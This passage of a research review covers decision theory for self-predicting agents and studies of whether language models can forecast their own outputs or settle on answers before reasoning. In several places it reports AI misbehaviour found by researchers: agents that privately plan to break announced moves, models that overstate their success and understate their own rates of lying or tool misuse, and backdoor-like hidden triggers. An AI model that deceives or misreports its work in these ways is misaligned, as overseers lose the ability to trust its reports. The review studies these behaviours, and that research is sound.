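The result depends on which outcome gets the small probability ε. If the agent assigned ε to the case in which it alone defects, it would still be certain of mutual cooperation in the limit, but it would expect a payoff of 3 from defecting. An agent facing an exact copy is right to assign ε to mutual defection instead, because any reasoning that led one to defect would lead the other to defect too. For two agents that are merely similar, that belief might be wrong, and they will not find out while they cooperate.

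Agents can also come to cooperate without being told that they are copies. Meulemans and colleagues consider a repeated game between two identical agents that care only about the current round. Each agent starts with a probability α that the other is a copy. Otherwise, it thinks, the two policies are independent draws from the same distribution. Let m_k be the probability that a policy drawn this way would defect in the first k rounds against a defector. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other is a copy is

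α / (α + (1 − α) · m_k)

A copy needs one draw that defects k times, while independent players need two, which is why the evidence favours the copy. The agent cooperates once this probability exceeds 1/2. Take α = 0.1, and suppose m_k halves with each of the first few rounds:

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Probability that the other is a copy | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | Defect |
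| 1 | 0.18 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.31 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.47 | Defect |
| 4 | 0.64 | Cooperate |

From then on both cooperate in every round. If the initial suspicion is too weak, they never start cooperating. For example, if m_k never falls below 0.2, because a fifth of the independent policies would defect forever, α must be above 1/6 for cooperation to start.

An agent that does not treat its actions as evidence can also reach the same outcome. If its hypotheses include an environment that copies its move, it may come to believe that cooperating causes the other player to cooperate. That belief is false, but its predictions are correct as long as the two players act alike.

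In more general environments, where agents must also learn what rewards their actions bring, the equilibrium concept excludes very little. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. For example, an agent can always take the $5 if it believes that any other action would be disastrous. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that AIXI can hold such beliefs too. A Bayesian agent will try an uncertain action if the information seems worth the risk, but not if it is confident that the action would be catastrophic.

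Meulemans and colleagues also define a stricter *embedded equilibrium*, in which all the agents use the same externally specified distribution to value actions they don't take. This rules out beliefs that an agent holds for no reason, but whoever chooses the distribution must then decide what would happen if an agent acted differently.

### Sink or swim

The agents so far have misjudged how the world would respond to an action. A self-predicting agent can also understand the world perfectly but misjudge what it would do next. In an example from a 2025 Alignment Forum post by Cole Wyeth, an agent stands beside a river. Staying on the bank is worth 0.5, crossing 1 and drowning 0. If the agent jumps in, it must then decide to swim.

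Suppose the agent chooses as Self-AIXI does, and its self-model gives it a 40% chance of swimming once it is in the water. It calculates

Value of jumping = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4

and stays on the bank. But if it ever were in the water, it would compare 1 with 0 and swim. The 40% is wrong, and since the agent never jumps, it never observes what it does in the water. Its self-model can be perfectly accurate about everything it does on the bank.

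An agent that planned its first two actions together would jump, because it would see that it would then swim. But an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead must still predict its later actions, so the problem returns when the crossing is longer. Suppose crossing takes seven more strokes than the agent plans, and its self-model gives each of those strokes an independent 90% chance. Jumping is then worth 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, and the agent stays.

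This bears on Catt and colleagues' main claim about Self-AIXI, that it ends up acting like AIXI despite looking only one step ahead. They reasoned that the self-model learns to predict an agent that plans one step, so planning one more step on top of it amounts to planning two, and so on. The proof needed an assumption about untried actions. Roughly, the gap between the best the agent could do and what its self-model predicts must not be much larger after an arbitrary action than after the actions it actually takes. The ratio must be below 1/γ, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. If γ is 0.9, the limit is about 1.11.

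The river example violates the assumption. After a jump, the agent could get 1 but expects 0.4, a shortfall of 0.6. After another turn on the bank, it could get at most 1 and expects 0.5, a shortfall of at most 0.5. The ratio of the first shortfall to the second is therefore at least 1.2.

Wyeth withdrew a convergence theorem for agents of this kind and indicated, without a full proof, that Self-AIXI can fail to become AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues proved that it can. For any fixed number of planning steps, there is a computable environment, and a programming language for measuring the length of hypotheses, in which the agent never comes to act optimally by its own beliefs about the environment, even though it has a grain of truth. The language matters because it determines which hypotheses have short programs and therefore large weights. Agents that plan further and further ahead over time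 avoid this failure, though they can still be wrong about what the world would do.

Wyeth leaves open how such an agent would behave if it could read its own source code. If the agent beside the river learned from its code that it swims whenever it is in the water, the 40% would become certainty, and it would jump. But it might also learn from the code whether it jumps at all. If it learned that it will stay on the bank, it would again face the difficulty of valuing an action it knows it won't take.

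### Replacing the assumption with exploration

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) drop the assumption about untried actions and instead use epsilon-exploration, in which Self-AIXI takes a random action with probability τ. They show that this version eventually does nearly as well as the best possible policy.

The argument shows that an agent that accurately predicts what happens must also accurately predict what would have happened if it had acted differently. With τ = 0.1 and two actions, the agent takes any given action with a probability of at least 0.05, so it follows any given sequence of three actions with a probability of at least 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. A serious error about such a sequence would therefore add a small but definite amount to the agent's total prediction error. Given a grain of truth, the total error shrinks towards zero, so errors about all short sequences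 must shrink too. Errors about long sequences matter less because the agent discounts later rewards, so for any desired accuracy, Kim and Lee need to control the errors only up to a certain number of steps ahead.

The agent beside the river now jumps in by accident once in 20 turns. In the water it swims with probability 0.95, and its self-model learns this. Jumping is then worth 0.95, so the agent starts to jump by choice.

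Kim and Lee still assume a grain of truth, which now means the exploring policy must be among the policies the agent considers. Reflective oracles can provide this. The agent also never becomes fully optimal, and a smaller allowed loss requires a smaller τ. Kim and Lee mainly study AIQI, an agent that predicts its own future reward directly and has no model of the environment. By their figures, τ can be at most 0.001 if γ is 0.9 and AIQI may fall short of optimal by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

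An agent like AIQI also relies on learning from its own behaviour. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail to find a good policy when it learns from another agent's behaviour, even where AIXI would succeed. It learns what an action leads to when followed by whatever the other agent did next. After watching someone who jumps into the river and never swims, it would value jumping at 0.

Exploration may undo the cooperation between twins, just as it led Garrabrant's agent to learn to defect against an imitator. Kim and Lee show that a group of AIQI agents approaches a Nash equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma between players who care little about later rounds, that equilibrium is mutual defection.

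Their standard of success also doesn't count permanent mistakes against the agent, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the situation the agent has reached. If a random move makes the agent drown, and drowning is final, the best policy from then on earns 0. The agent also earns 0, so it counts as optimal.

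## How well language models predict their own outputs

Researchers can test how well a language model predicts its own outputs. They ask the model how it would respond to a prompt, give it that prompt in a separate conversation, and compare its prediction with its response.

A self-forecast differs from the prediction a language model uses to write. To write, the model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and adds one of them to the text. This prediction produces the output, so it can't be wrong about it. The model makes a self-forecast in one conversation and responds to the prompt in another, so the forecast may not match the response.

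In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ask a model to predict a property of its own response to a prompt, such as the second character. If the model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". They ask for a property because a model asked for the whole response could ignore the question about itself and just complete the sentence. They also don't let the model write out its reasoning, because it could then write the completion first and read off the letter.

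### Scoring a forecast

Suppose model A continues 100 number sequences, adding an even number to 70 of them and an odd number to 30. In separate conversations, A predicts whether the number it adds to each sequence will be even or odd. Model B makes the same predictions about A.

| Forecaster | Correct when A's number is even | Correct when it is odd | Accuracy | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
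| Model A | 60 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 84% | 14 points |
| Model B | 58 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 73% | 3 points |
| Always guessing "even" | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70% | 0 |

Model B's 73% is only 3 points above the score from always guessing A's most common answer. Model A scores 11 points higher than B, which could mean that A has information about itself that B lacks, or only that A is better at forecasting in general. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by also having both models forecast B's answers.

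Probability forecasts are usually scored by their squared error. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely its solution to a coding problem was to use any of a list of built-in functions. The model answered 0.92, but only one of its five solutions used one, a rate of 0.20, so it scored 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.48. An answer of 0.5 would have scored 0.91, so 0.48 is poor. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that always gives the model's average rate.

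### Forecasts by the model and by another model

Without special training, the models that Binder and colleagues tested did about as well as guessing the commonest answer. Training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% on kinds of prompts it hadn't trained on. Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o to forecast Llama 70B's answers, and Llama 70B to forecast GPT-4o's:

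| Whose answers | Forecasts by Llama 70B | Forecasts by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own outputs better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. GPT-4o also had enough examples, since its accuracy at predicting Llama's outputs levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, had an advantage of only 0.8 points when predicting its own outputs.

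Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own answers matched the new ones 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time, so it had not just memorised facts about its earlier behaviour.

One proposed explanation is that a model predicts a property of its response by working out the response internally and then identifying the property. This would explain why the trained models failed on longer responses. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. GPT-4o could not predict even the third word of its output.

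The advantage of self-prediction also disappeared when Llama 70B had to predict whether it would change an answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" After training, Llama predicted this with 74.5% accuracy, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o predicting Llama's behavior and a baseline of 50%.

### Privileged access

You can tell that you are hungry without watching how much you eat. This ability to know about oneself in a way that outside observers can't is called *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains why a correct self-report doesn't prove that a language model has privileged access. After writing a sentence, a model can sometimes identify its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. But another model can infer the temperature just as well by reading the prompt and the sentence.

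In the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, both models learn from the same examples, but a model still resembles itself more closely than it resembles any other model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that this resemblance could produce a model's advantage in predicting itself without privileged access. In the example with the number sequences, if a near-twin of A, identical except for the random numbers that started its training, also forecast A's answers with 84% accuracy, then A's lead over B would reflect similarity rather than privileged access.

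Song and colleagues applied this control to 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, including pairs that differed only in their random starting point. They measured each model's knowledge of grammar in two ways:

- They calculated which of two nearly identical sentences the model gave a higher probability.
- They asked the model which sentence was better English.

If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues found no such effect. The correlation between answers and probabilities was at most 0.25 even within a single model. They got the same result when models chose between two possible next words, including in strings of random words where neither choice was correct.

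These models had no training in self-prediction, and the test concerned probabilities inside the model, not forecasts of written answers. The result therefore doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, but it identifies a control that their comparison lacked. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two papers. A model may predict itself better because it has access to the concepts it has learned, without being aware of its own processing.

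Another control compares the model with a predictor that sees only the input. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models predict labels that researchers calculate from the models' own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the words of the input did as well as the models. When Singh and colleagues assigned labels at random before defining the internal signal, so that the signal no longer tracked the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

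### Newer models

Some of the 2026 results favour privileged access. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested models without special training in self-prediction. The models predicted a given word of their response, from the first to the tenth, with 38% to 60% accuracy. Across the full set of tasks, models tended to predict themselves better than other models predicted them. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

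Naphade and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to the choices it made after reasoning than were the answers it gave when told to choose immediately. This doesn't show whether making a prediction affects the choice.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a similar advantage for explanations. A model's explanation of its own answer helped others predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a model in another family did, even when the other model was stronger. But models from different families are also less alike, so similarity between models, which Song and colleagues gave as their explanation, could also account for this result.

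The broadest test found almost no self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. They measured how often each model did these things in different conditions, such as different school subjects, and asked the model to forecast the rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the forecasts rose and fell exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 would mean no relation:

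| Source of the forecast | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' forecasts about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI in general. Its forecasts correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). The average of other models' actual behaviour predicted the model's behaviour much better, with a correlation of 0.53.

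Models might have done poorly at predicting which school subjects they would find hard because they found similar subjects hard, which left little for self-knowledge to add. But on tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, Blandfort and Pawar estimate that about 97% of the measurable variation was specific to the model. The forecasts were still poor there, though forecasting a long interaction from its opening is hard for any predictor.

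The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was that models forecast rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, given the same description. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly forecast that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure in any subject.

### Forecasting the effect of a changed prompt

Language models are often wrong about counterfactuals about their own behaviour. Zeng and colleagues gave three models a word problem about two people's combined weight, whose answer is 623 pounds. The researchers then added a note saying that one person's recorded weight was a pound less than the problem implied.

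| Model | Answered 622 after the note | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 10 times | No change |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 of 10 times | No change |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 times | No change |

All three forecast that they would ignore the note and do the arithmetic. Only Claude usually did.

This was one of nine tasks that Zeng and colleagues gave to 18 models. On a scale where 0 is no better than the simple rule and 1 is the maximum, the best model averaged 0.147. Even that score is inflated, because they set the baseline at zero for two of the nine tasks, so any success on those two counts in full.

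Training can improve a model's predictions of its own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds odd behaviour in a model's responses and edits the prompts to discover the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30. They then trained two other models to predict whether edits like this would change their own behaviour. Both became much more accurate, including on prompts from a source not used in training.

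The improvement did not depend on privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other, and each model predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself. Zeng and colleagues found that a trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, although one pair of models showed an advantage for self-prediction on one task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

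Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour and found that it shifted, so the forecasts partly described how the models behaved before training. An accurate forecast would have to be a fixed point, one that still holds after the model has learned it. The shift may be small if the training is light. Zeng and colleagues updated the correct answers during training, which made no significant difference.

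A model does not need to predict its own output if it can run a copy of itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly fail to estimate what they would have decided in a different situation. To address this, it lets a model send a modified prompt to a copy of itself and read the response.

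### Describing learned habits

Models are better at describing some habits they learned in training. Song and colleagues report that Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code, and the models then said their code was insecure without having been trained to describe it. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), models in the same research could also describe their acquired attitude to risk and the hidden cues that triggered certain behaviour.

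These are descriptions of a general tendency, not forecasts of a particular response. Song and colleagues suggest that the models may not have needed to examine themselves, because their original training text may already have linked insecure code with statements about writing dangerous code. Learning to write insecure code could then have made those statements more likely.

### Forecasts of success

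An agent deciding whether to attempt a task needs to estimate its chance of succeeding. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for this estimate before each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave higher estimates on average to the tasks they went on to solve than to the ones they failed.

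In another experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row. A completed job earned $1 and a failed one cost $1. Barkan and colleagues chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them. Accepting every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that perfectly predicted which jobs it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even.

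Sonnet's profits rose mainly because it became more cautious, since it barely improved at distinguishing jobs it could do from jobs it couldn't. The models' decisions were reasonable given their estimates, so their bad choices came from inaccurate forecasts. Fudenberg and Levine argue that an agent tends to discover when it has overrated an action. This applies only in part here, because the models saw their failures but all kept predicting a success rate above 50%.

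Working on a task doesn't reliably improve a model's forecast of its own success either. Barkan and colleagues had ten models work on longer software tasks and asked for a new estimate after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at distinguishing success from failure at the end than at the start. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent estimated its success rate at 77% after finishing its attempts, but the true rate was 22%. Telling agents to look for bugs in their work made these estimates more accurate, but they were still too high.

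Estimates made during a task also need to be compared with a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a small agent that gave itself a 50% chance of success at the start of every task in a sample of 64, so its first forecast contained no information. Yet when the researchers pooled its estimates from all steps, a randomly chosen estimate from a successful attempt was higher than one from a failed attempt about 78% of the time. The step-count baseline can do as well, because failed attempts tend to run longer. The researchers therefore look for foresight in the earliest steps, where this baseline is no better than chance.

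### Whether forecasts are improving

An agent can know its choice too early whether its forecast comes from privileged access or from general knowledge of AI, so the problem depends on how accurate the forecast is. Models forecast best when the response is short and the question is about a simple property of it, but even then a trained GPT-4o was right only about half the time. Models are poor at forecasting long responses, how a changed prompt will affect their output, and how often they will misbehave or succeed.

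More capable models have not clearly been better at predicting their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar compared six smaller models with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on four evaluations. The correlation between self-forecasts and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the stronger models, with an uncertainty range of −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. When the three stronger models saw the exact questions, reasoning first improved the self-forecasts of two of them, but it improved their forecasts about AI in general by a similar amount. Zeng and colleagues found that some smaller models beat the baseline by more than stronger ones did when forecasting whether an edit would change their answer.

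The clearest improvement is in models' predictions of whether they will succeed at a task. Barkan and colleagues found that more capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at identifying the tasks they could do, but found no such trend among GPT or Llama models. Developers have since released stronger models than any in these studies, and those models may predict their own behavior better.

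## Language models that settle on an answer before reasoning

An agent's forecast of its own choice can affect that choice even if its self-model is inaccurate. An agent may take the $5 only because it expects to, and a language model that leans towards an answer early may go on to defend it. The lean may exist only in the model's internal activity before it writes any reasoning, or the context may already contain an answer or plan written by the model or someone else.

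### Answers that can be read in advance

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that models often gave the same answer when researchers shortened or corrupted this reasoning, which suggested that the models sometimes settled on an answer before writing it out.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer inside the model. They gave five small models questions with two possible answers and recorded each model's internal activity just before the working began. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the final answer from that activity. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing:

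| Task | Probe's score across the five models | Average accuracy gained by writing out the working |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1 point |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | None |
| Judging whether sports sentences are plausible | 0.81–0.96 | 9 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 10 points |

The probe did best on the tasks where reasoning helped least. The models may have settled early on those tasks because they already had the best answer they could reach.

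Larger reasoning models show a similar pattern. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B using probes, forced early answers and a second model that read their written reasoning. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probes and forced answers revealed the final answer well before the second model could identify it. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning on these questions revealed its answer about as fast as the model reached it, while GPT-OSS still showed about half the gap it had on MMLU.

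When the reasoning does matter, models often settle on an answer suddenly. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped three models after each sentence of their reasoning and made them answer, using only problems where the reasoning had made a substantial difference. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Gemma 4 often settled after 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The models then kept writing, often about checking the answer, but this had little effect on it.

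Scalena and colleagues also changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers up to the decisive sentence, compared with 95% when they altered the numbers after it. The second test left the decisive sentence intact, so the model could still take its answer from it.

Settling on an answer halfway through is fine if the reasoning up to then produced it. But a model can also settle on something it was only trying out. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) examined puzzles with several correct solutions, where a model might write "Suppose E4 = V2" as it worked. It resampled the rest of the reasoning from different places and found that commitment to one answer rose by 11 to 44 points around the first such trial.

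### Whether an early answer bends the reasoning

To test whether the early signal affects the answer, Cox and colleagues pushed the model's internal activity towards "yes" or "no" while it wrote out its reasoning. This often reversed the answer, more often than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions. In one case, a model that had correctly answered a question about Lionel Messi wrote after the push that he was a basketball player, and used this to support the opposite answer.

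Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did the same with a model's decision to call a software tool. Their probes predicted the decision with a score above 0.9 before the model began reasoning. At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction of steering. For example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play a song when its only tool was a volume control. The model normally explained that it couldn't. When steered, it still recognised that the user wanted to hear the song, but treated the volume control as a way to play it and set the volume to 100.

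These experiments show that pressure towards an answer can change the reasons a model gives. They don't show how often a model's own early inclination has this effect, because the researchers applied that pressure throughout the model's reasoning.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) examines a model's initial preference for an answer when nobody has induced one. Jo told Qwen3-8B that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash the car. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, though the car has to be at the car wash. Letting it reason at length first barely helped. Jo also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words. In five of six runs that ended with "drive", the tool's output was "walk" just before the model answered, so the model can sometimes overcome its initial preference. The study tested only one question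 on one model.

### Planning a rhyme

An early commitment can also be useful. In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it, which lets the line lead up to the word. According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), the Anthropic researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Finding a planned word inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter test, which replaces the model's internal state at one point with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. If the new line takes the other rhyme, the model was using the plan.

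Models differ on these tests. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that intervening at the line break can change the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. *Planning or Improvisation?* reports that, across 8,640 lines in several small models, intervening changed the rhyme only at the point where the model wrote it. Larger models may plan more, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that even they did little planning at the start of a couplet's second line and referred back to the rhyme near the end of that line.

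### Acting after stating an answer

A model that states what it will do doesn't always do it. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents in repeated games write a private plan, announce a move to the other players and then act. The same model kept every announcement in some games and broke nearly all of them in others. Agents had planned most of these breaks in private, including over 90% of them in the settings where deception was most common. The broken announcements were therefore not self-fulfilling, although the private plans may have been.

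A plan may need to be written down to affect later replies. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes telling models to choose secretly among ten options. Because every run then had the same transcript, and so the same internal state, no run held a choice of its own. The models' later answers were spread across the options. When the researchers instead wrote a particular secret choice into the context, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability. In another test, a model that had openly chosen an option later preferred it about 99% of the time.

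The most informative experiment compares a model that can see its earlier answer with one that can't. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then asked again, either showing the first answer or replacing it with "xx". Most of the second prompts also included advice from a fictitious model. The table shows how often the answer changed:

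| Situation | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all kinds of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Advice favours the other option | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Invented cities, with all latitudes in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| First answer credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

Seeing its own answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information. The effect vanished when the prompt attributed the answer to another model of similar size, so seeing an answer was not enough to cause it.

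The model also didn't blindly copy its earlier answer. In a separate test, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even. When they replaced its correct answer with the wrong one, it changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed the answer it had given.

*Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) also suggests that it matters whether a choice is presented to a model as its own. GPT-4o wrote essays for or against Vladimir Putin and then rated him. Its ratings moved towards the position it had argued, and moved further when it had been told it was free to choose which essay to write.

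### Commitments planted by someone else

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted "Yes" or "No" into a conversation as the model's own reply, then measured the effect on its answer to a different question about the same subject. For example, the first question might be whether chess is a sport and the second whether it is mainly a hobby. The study covered 22 open models and 3,600 pairs of questions.

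The planted answer affected the next one in every model, but not always in the same direction. A planted "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely for every pair of questions in Qwen3-0.6B, but for only 19% of pairs in Llama 3.1 8B. Some reversals are reasonable, since someone who calls chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But in one version of Qwen3-4B, the share of pairs where a second "Yes" became more likely rose from 12% to 81% when Armstrong told the model to act as an assistant instead of a survey respondent. The logical relationship between the questions can't explain that difference, because the questions were the same.

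Planted mistakes also spread:

- *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that when models chose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, they repeated a mistake already in the conversation over 75% of the time.
- *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inserted errors into the record of a long task. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made, and larger models were not immune.
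- *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a faulty draft. GPT-OSS-20B did much worse than without the draft even when it had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, while Nemotron models partly recovered.

A model can sometimes tell that words attributed to it are not its own. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers put an out-of-place word in a model's reply, and the model normally said it had not meant to write it. When they also inserted the matching concept into the model's earlier internal activity, it claimed the word was intentional. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) likewise found that models detect planted text by comparing it with a stored intention. A planted forecast might therefore have less influence if it conflicts with what the model was about to do.

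Descriptions of a model's character can also change its behaviour. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) found that giving a model a belief about itself in its prompt shifted its choices towards that belief. This happened in all ten models tested, by 6.7 to 21.4 points with the most effective wording. Descriptions in training data can have an effect too. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and found that adding more text about well-behaved AI cut their rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%.

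These studies planted answers, mistakes and general beliefs. A more direct way to test the effect of a planted forecast would be to tell a model which of two options it is about to choose, then compare its choice with the one it makes without the forecast.

### How close this is to the five-and-ten problem

The agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the $5 because its forecast makes the $10 look worthless. A language model might value both options correctly and still write whatever fits its earlier words. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that it might also treat its earlier answer as a sign that it had good reasons.

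Their confidence scores can't distinguish between these explanations. The scores come from the probability that the model writes "a" or "b", so they measure its readiness to give an answer, not a separate estimate of what each option is worth. With only two options, greater confidence in one also means less confidence in the other.

A better experiment would give a model two options with different payoffs, plant a forecast and ask in separate conversations what each option would bring. The explanations predict different results:

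- If the forecast corrupts the valuation, the model's estimate for the other option should fall. Supplying the correct estimate should then restore the choice.
- If the model is only being consistent, its estimates should stay accurate while its choice shifts.
- If it treats the forecast as evidence of good reasons, the effect should disappear when the model learns that a coin toss produced the forecast.

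Neither Kumaran and colleagues nor Armstrong measured the value of each option separately. The closest evidence is the reasoning that Cox and colleagues collected after steering models to wrong answers. Sometimes the model invented false facts to support the answer, as with Messi, which resembles a corrupted valuation. In other cases it stated true facts and then gave an answer that didn't follow, which looks more like continuing towards a fixed conclusion. However, the steering acted on every word, so it could have produced the false facts directly.

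In the test with even numbers, the model usually rejected a planted answer when the right one was obvious. This suggests a more basic difference from the proof-searching agent, which fails even though the better choice is obvious, because its spurious proof is valid and further reasoning can't refute it. The language model's earlier answer influences its choice, but better reasons can still outweigh that answer.

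### Remedies and their tests

The simplest remedy is to have the model compare the options before naming one. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) tested a version of this on diffusion language models, which can fill in a text out of order and so may settle on an answer before finishing the reasoning. Delaying the answer made all three models more accurate than delaying part of the reasoning did. The test's layout encouraged early answers, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), asking models to reason before answering cut the rate at which they adopted a planted majority's answer from 13.3% to 6.7%.

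Reasoning first can also make answers worse. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system that matches statements to images. Making it answer before explaining corrected 29 of 500 answers, apparently because its reasoning about false statements had been misleading it, but made eight correct answers wrong.

Sampling several answers independently gives the model a chance to start differently, which could help because a bad start is hard to escape. *ParaThinker* (2025) took the openings of failed attempts at competition mathematics problems and had a small model continue them. The model recovered less often when the opening was longer. In *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025), sharing findings between parallel attempts reduced the drop in accuracy from a bad opening from 19.88 to 7.81 percentage points in a 14-billion-parameter model.

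But separate attempts may make the same mistake. Scalena and colleagues found that two attempts by gpt-oss-20b at the same problem typically shared most of their interim guesses. If a model gives the wrong answer 85% of the time, as Qwen3-8B did in its best results on the car wash question, the majority of five independent answers will be wrong about 97% of the time.

Another approach is to train models to recover from a wrong start. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) trained models to continue from failed attempts. After this training, starting with the first 30% of a wrong solution lowered their accuracy by 3.3 or 6.5 points, compared with 12 points before, but they also benefited slightly less from correct openings.

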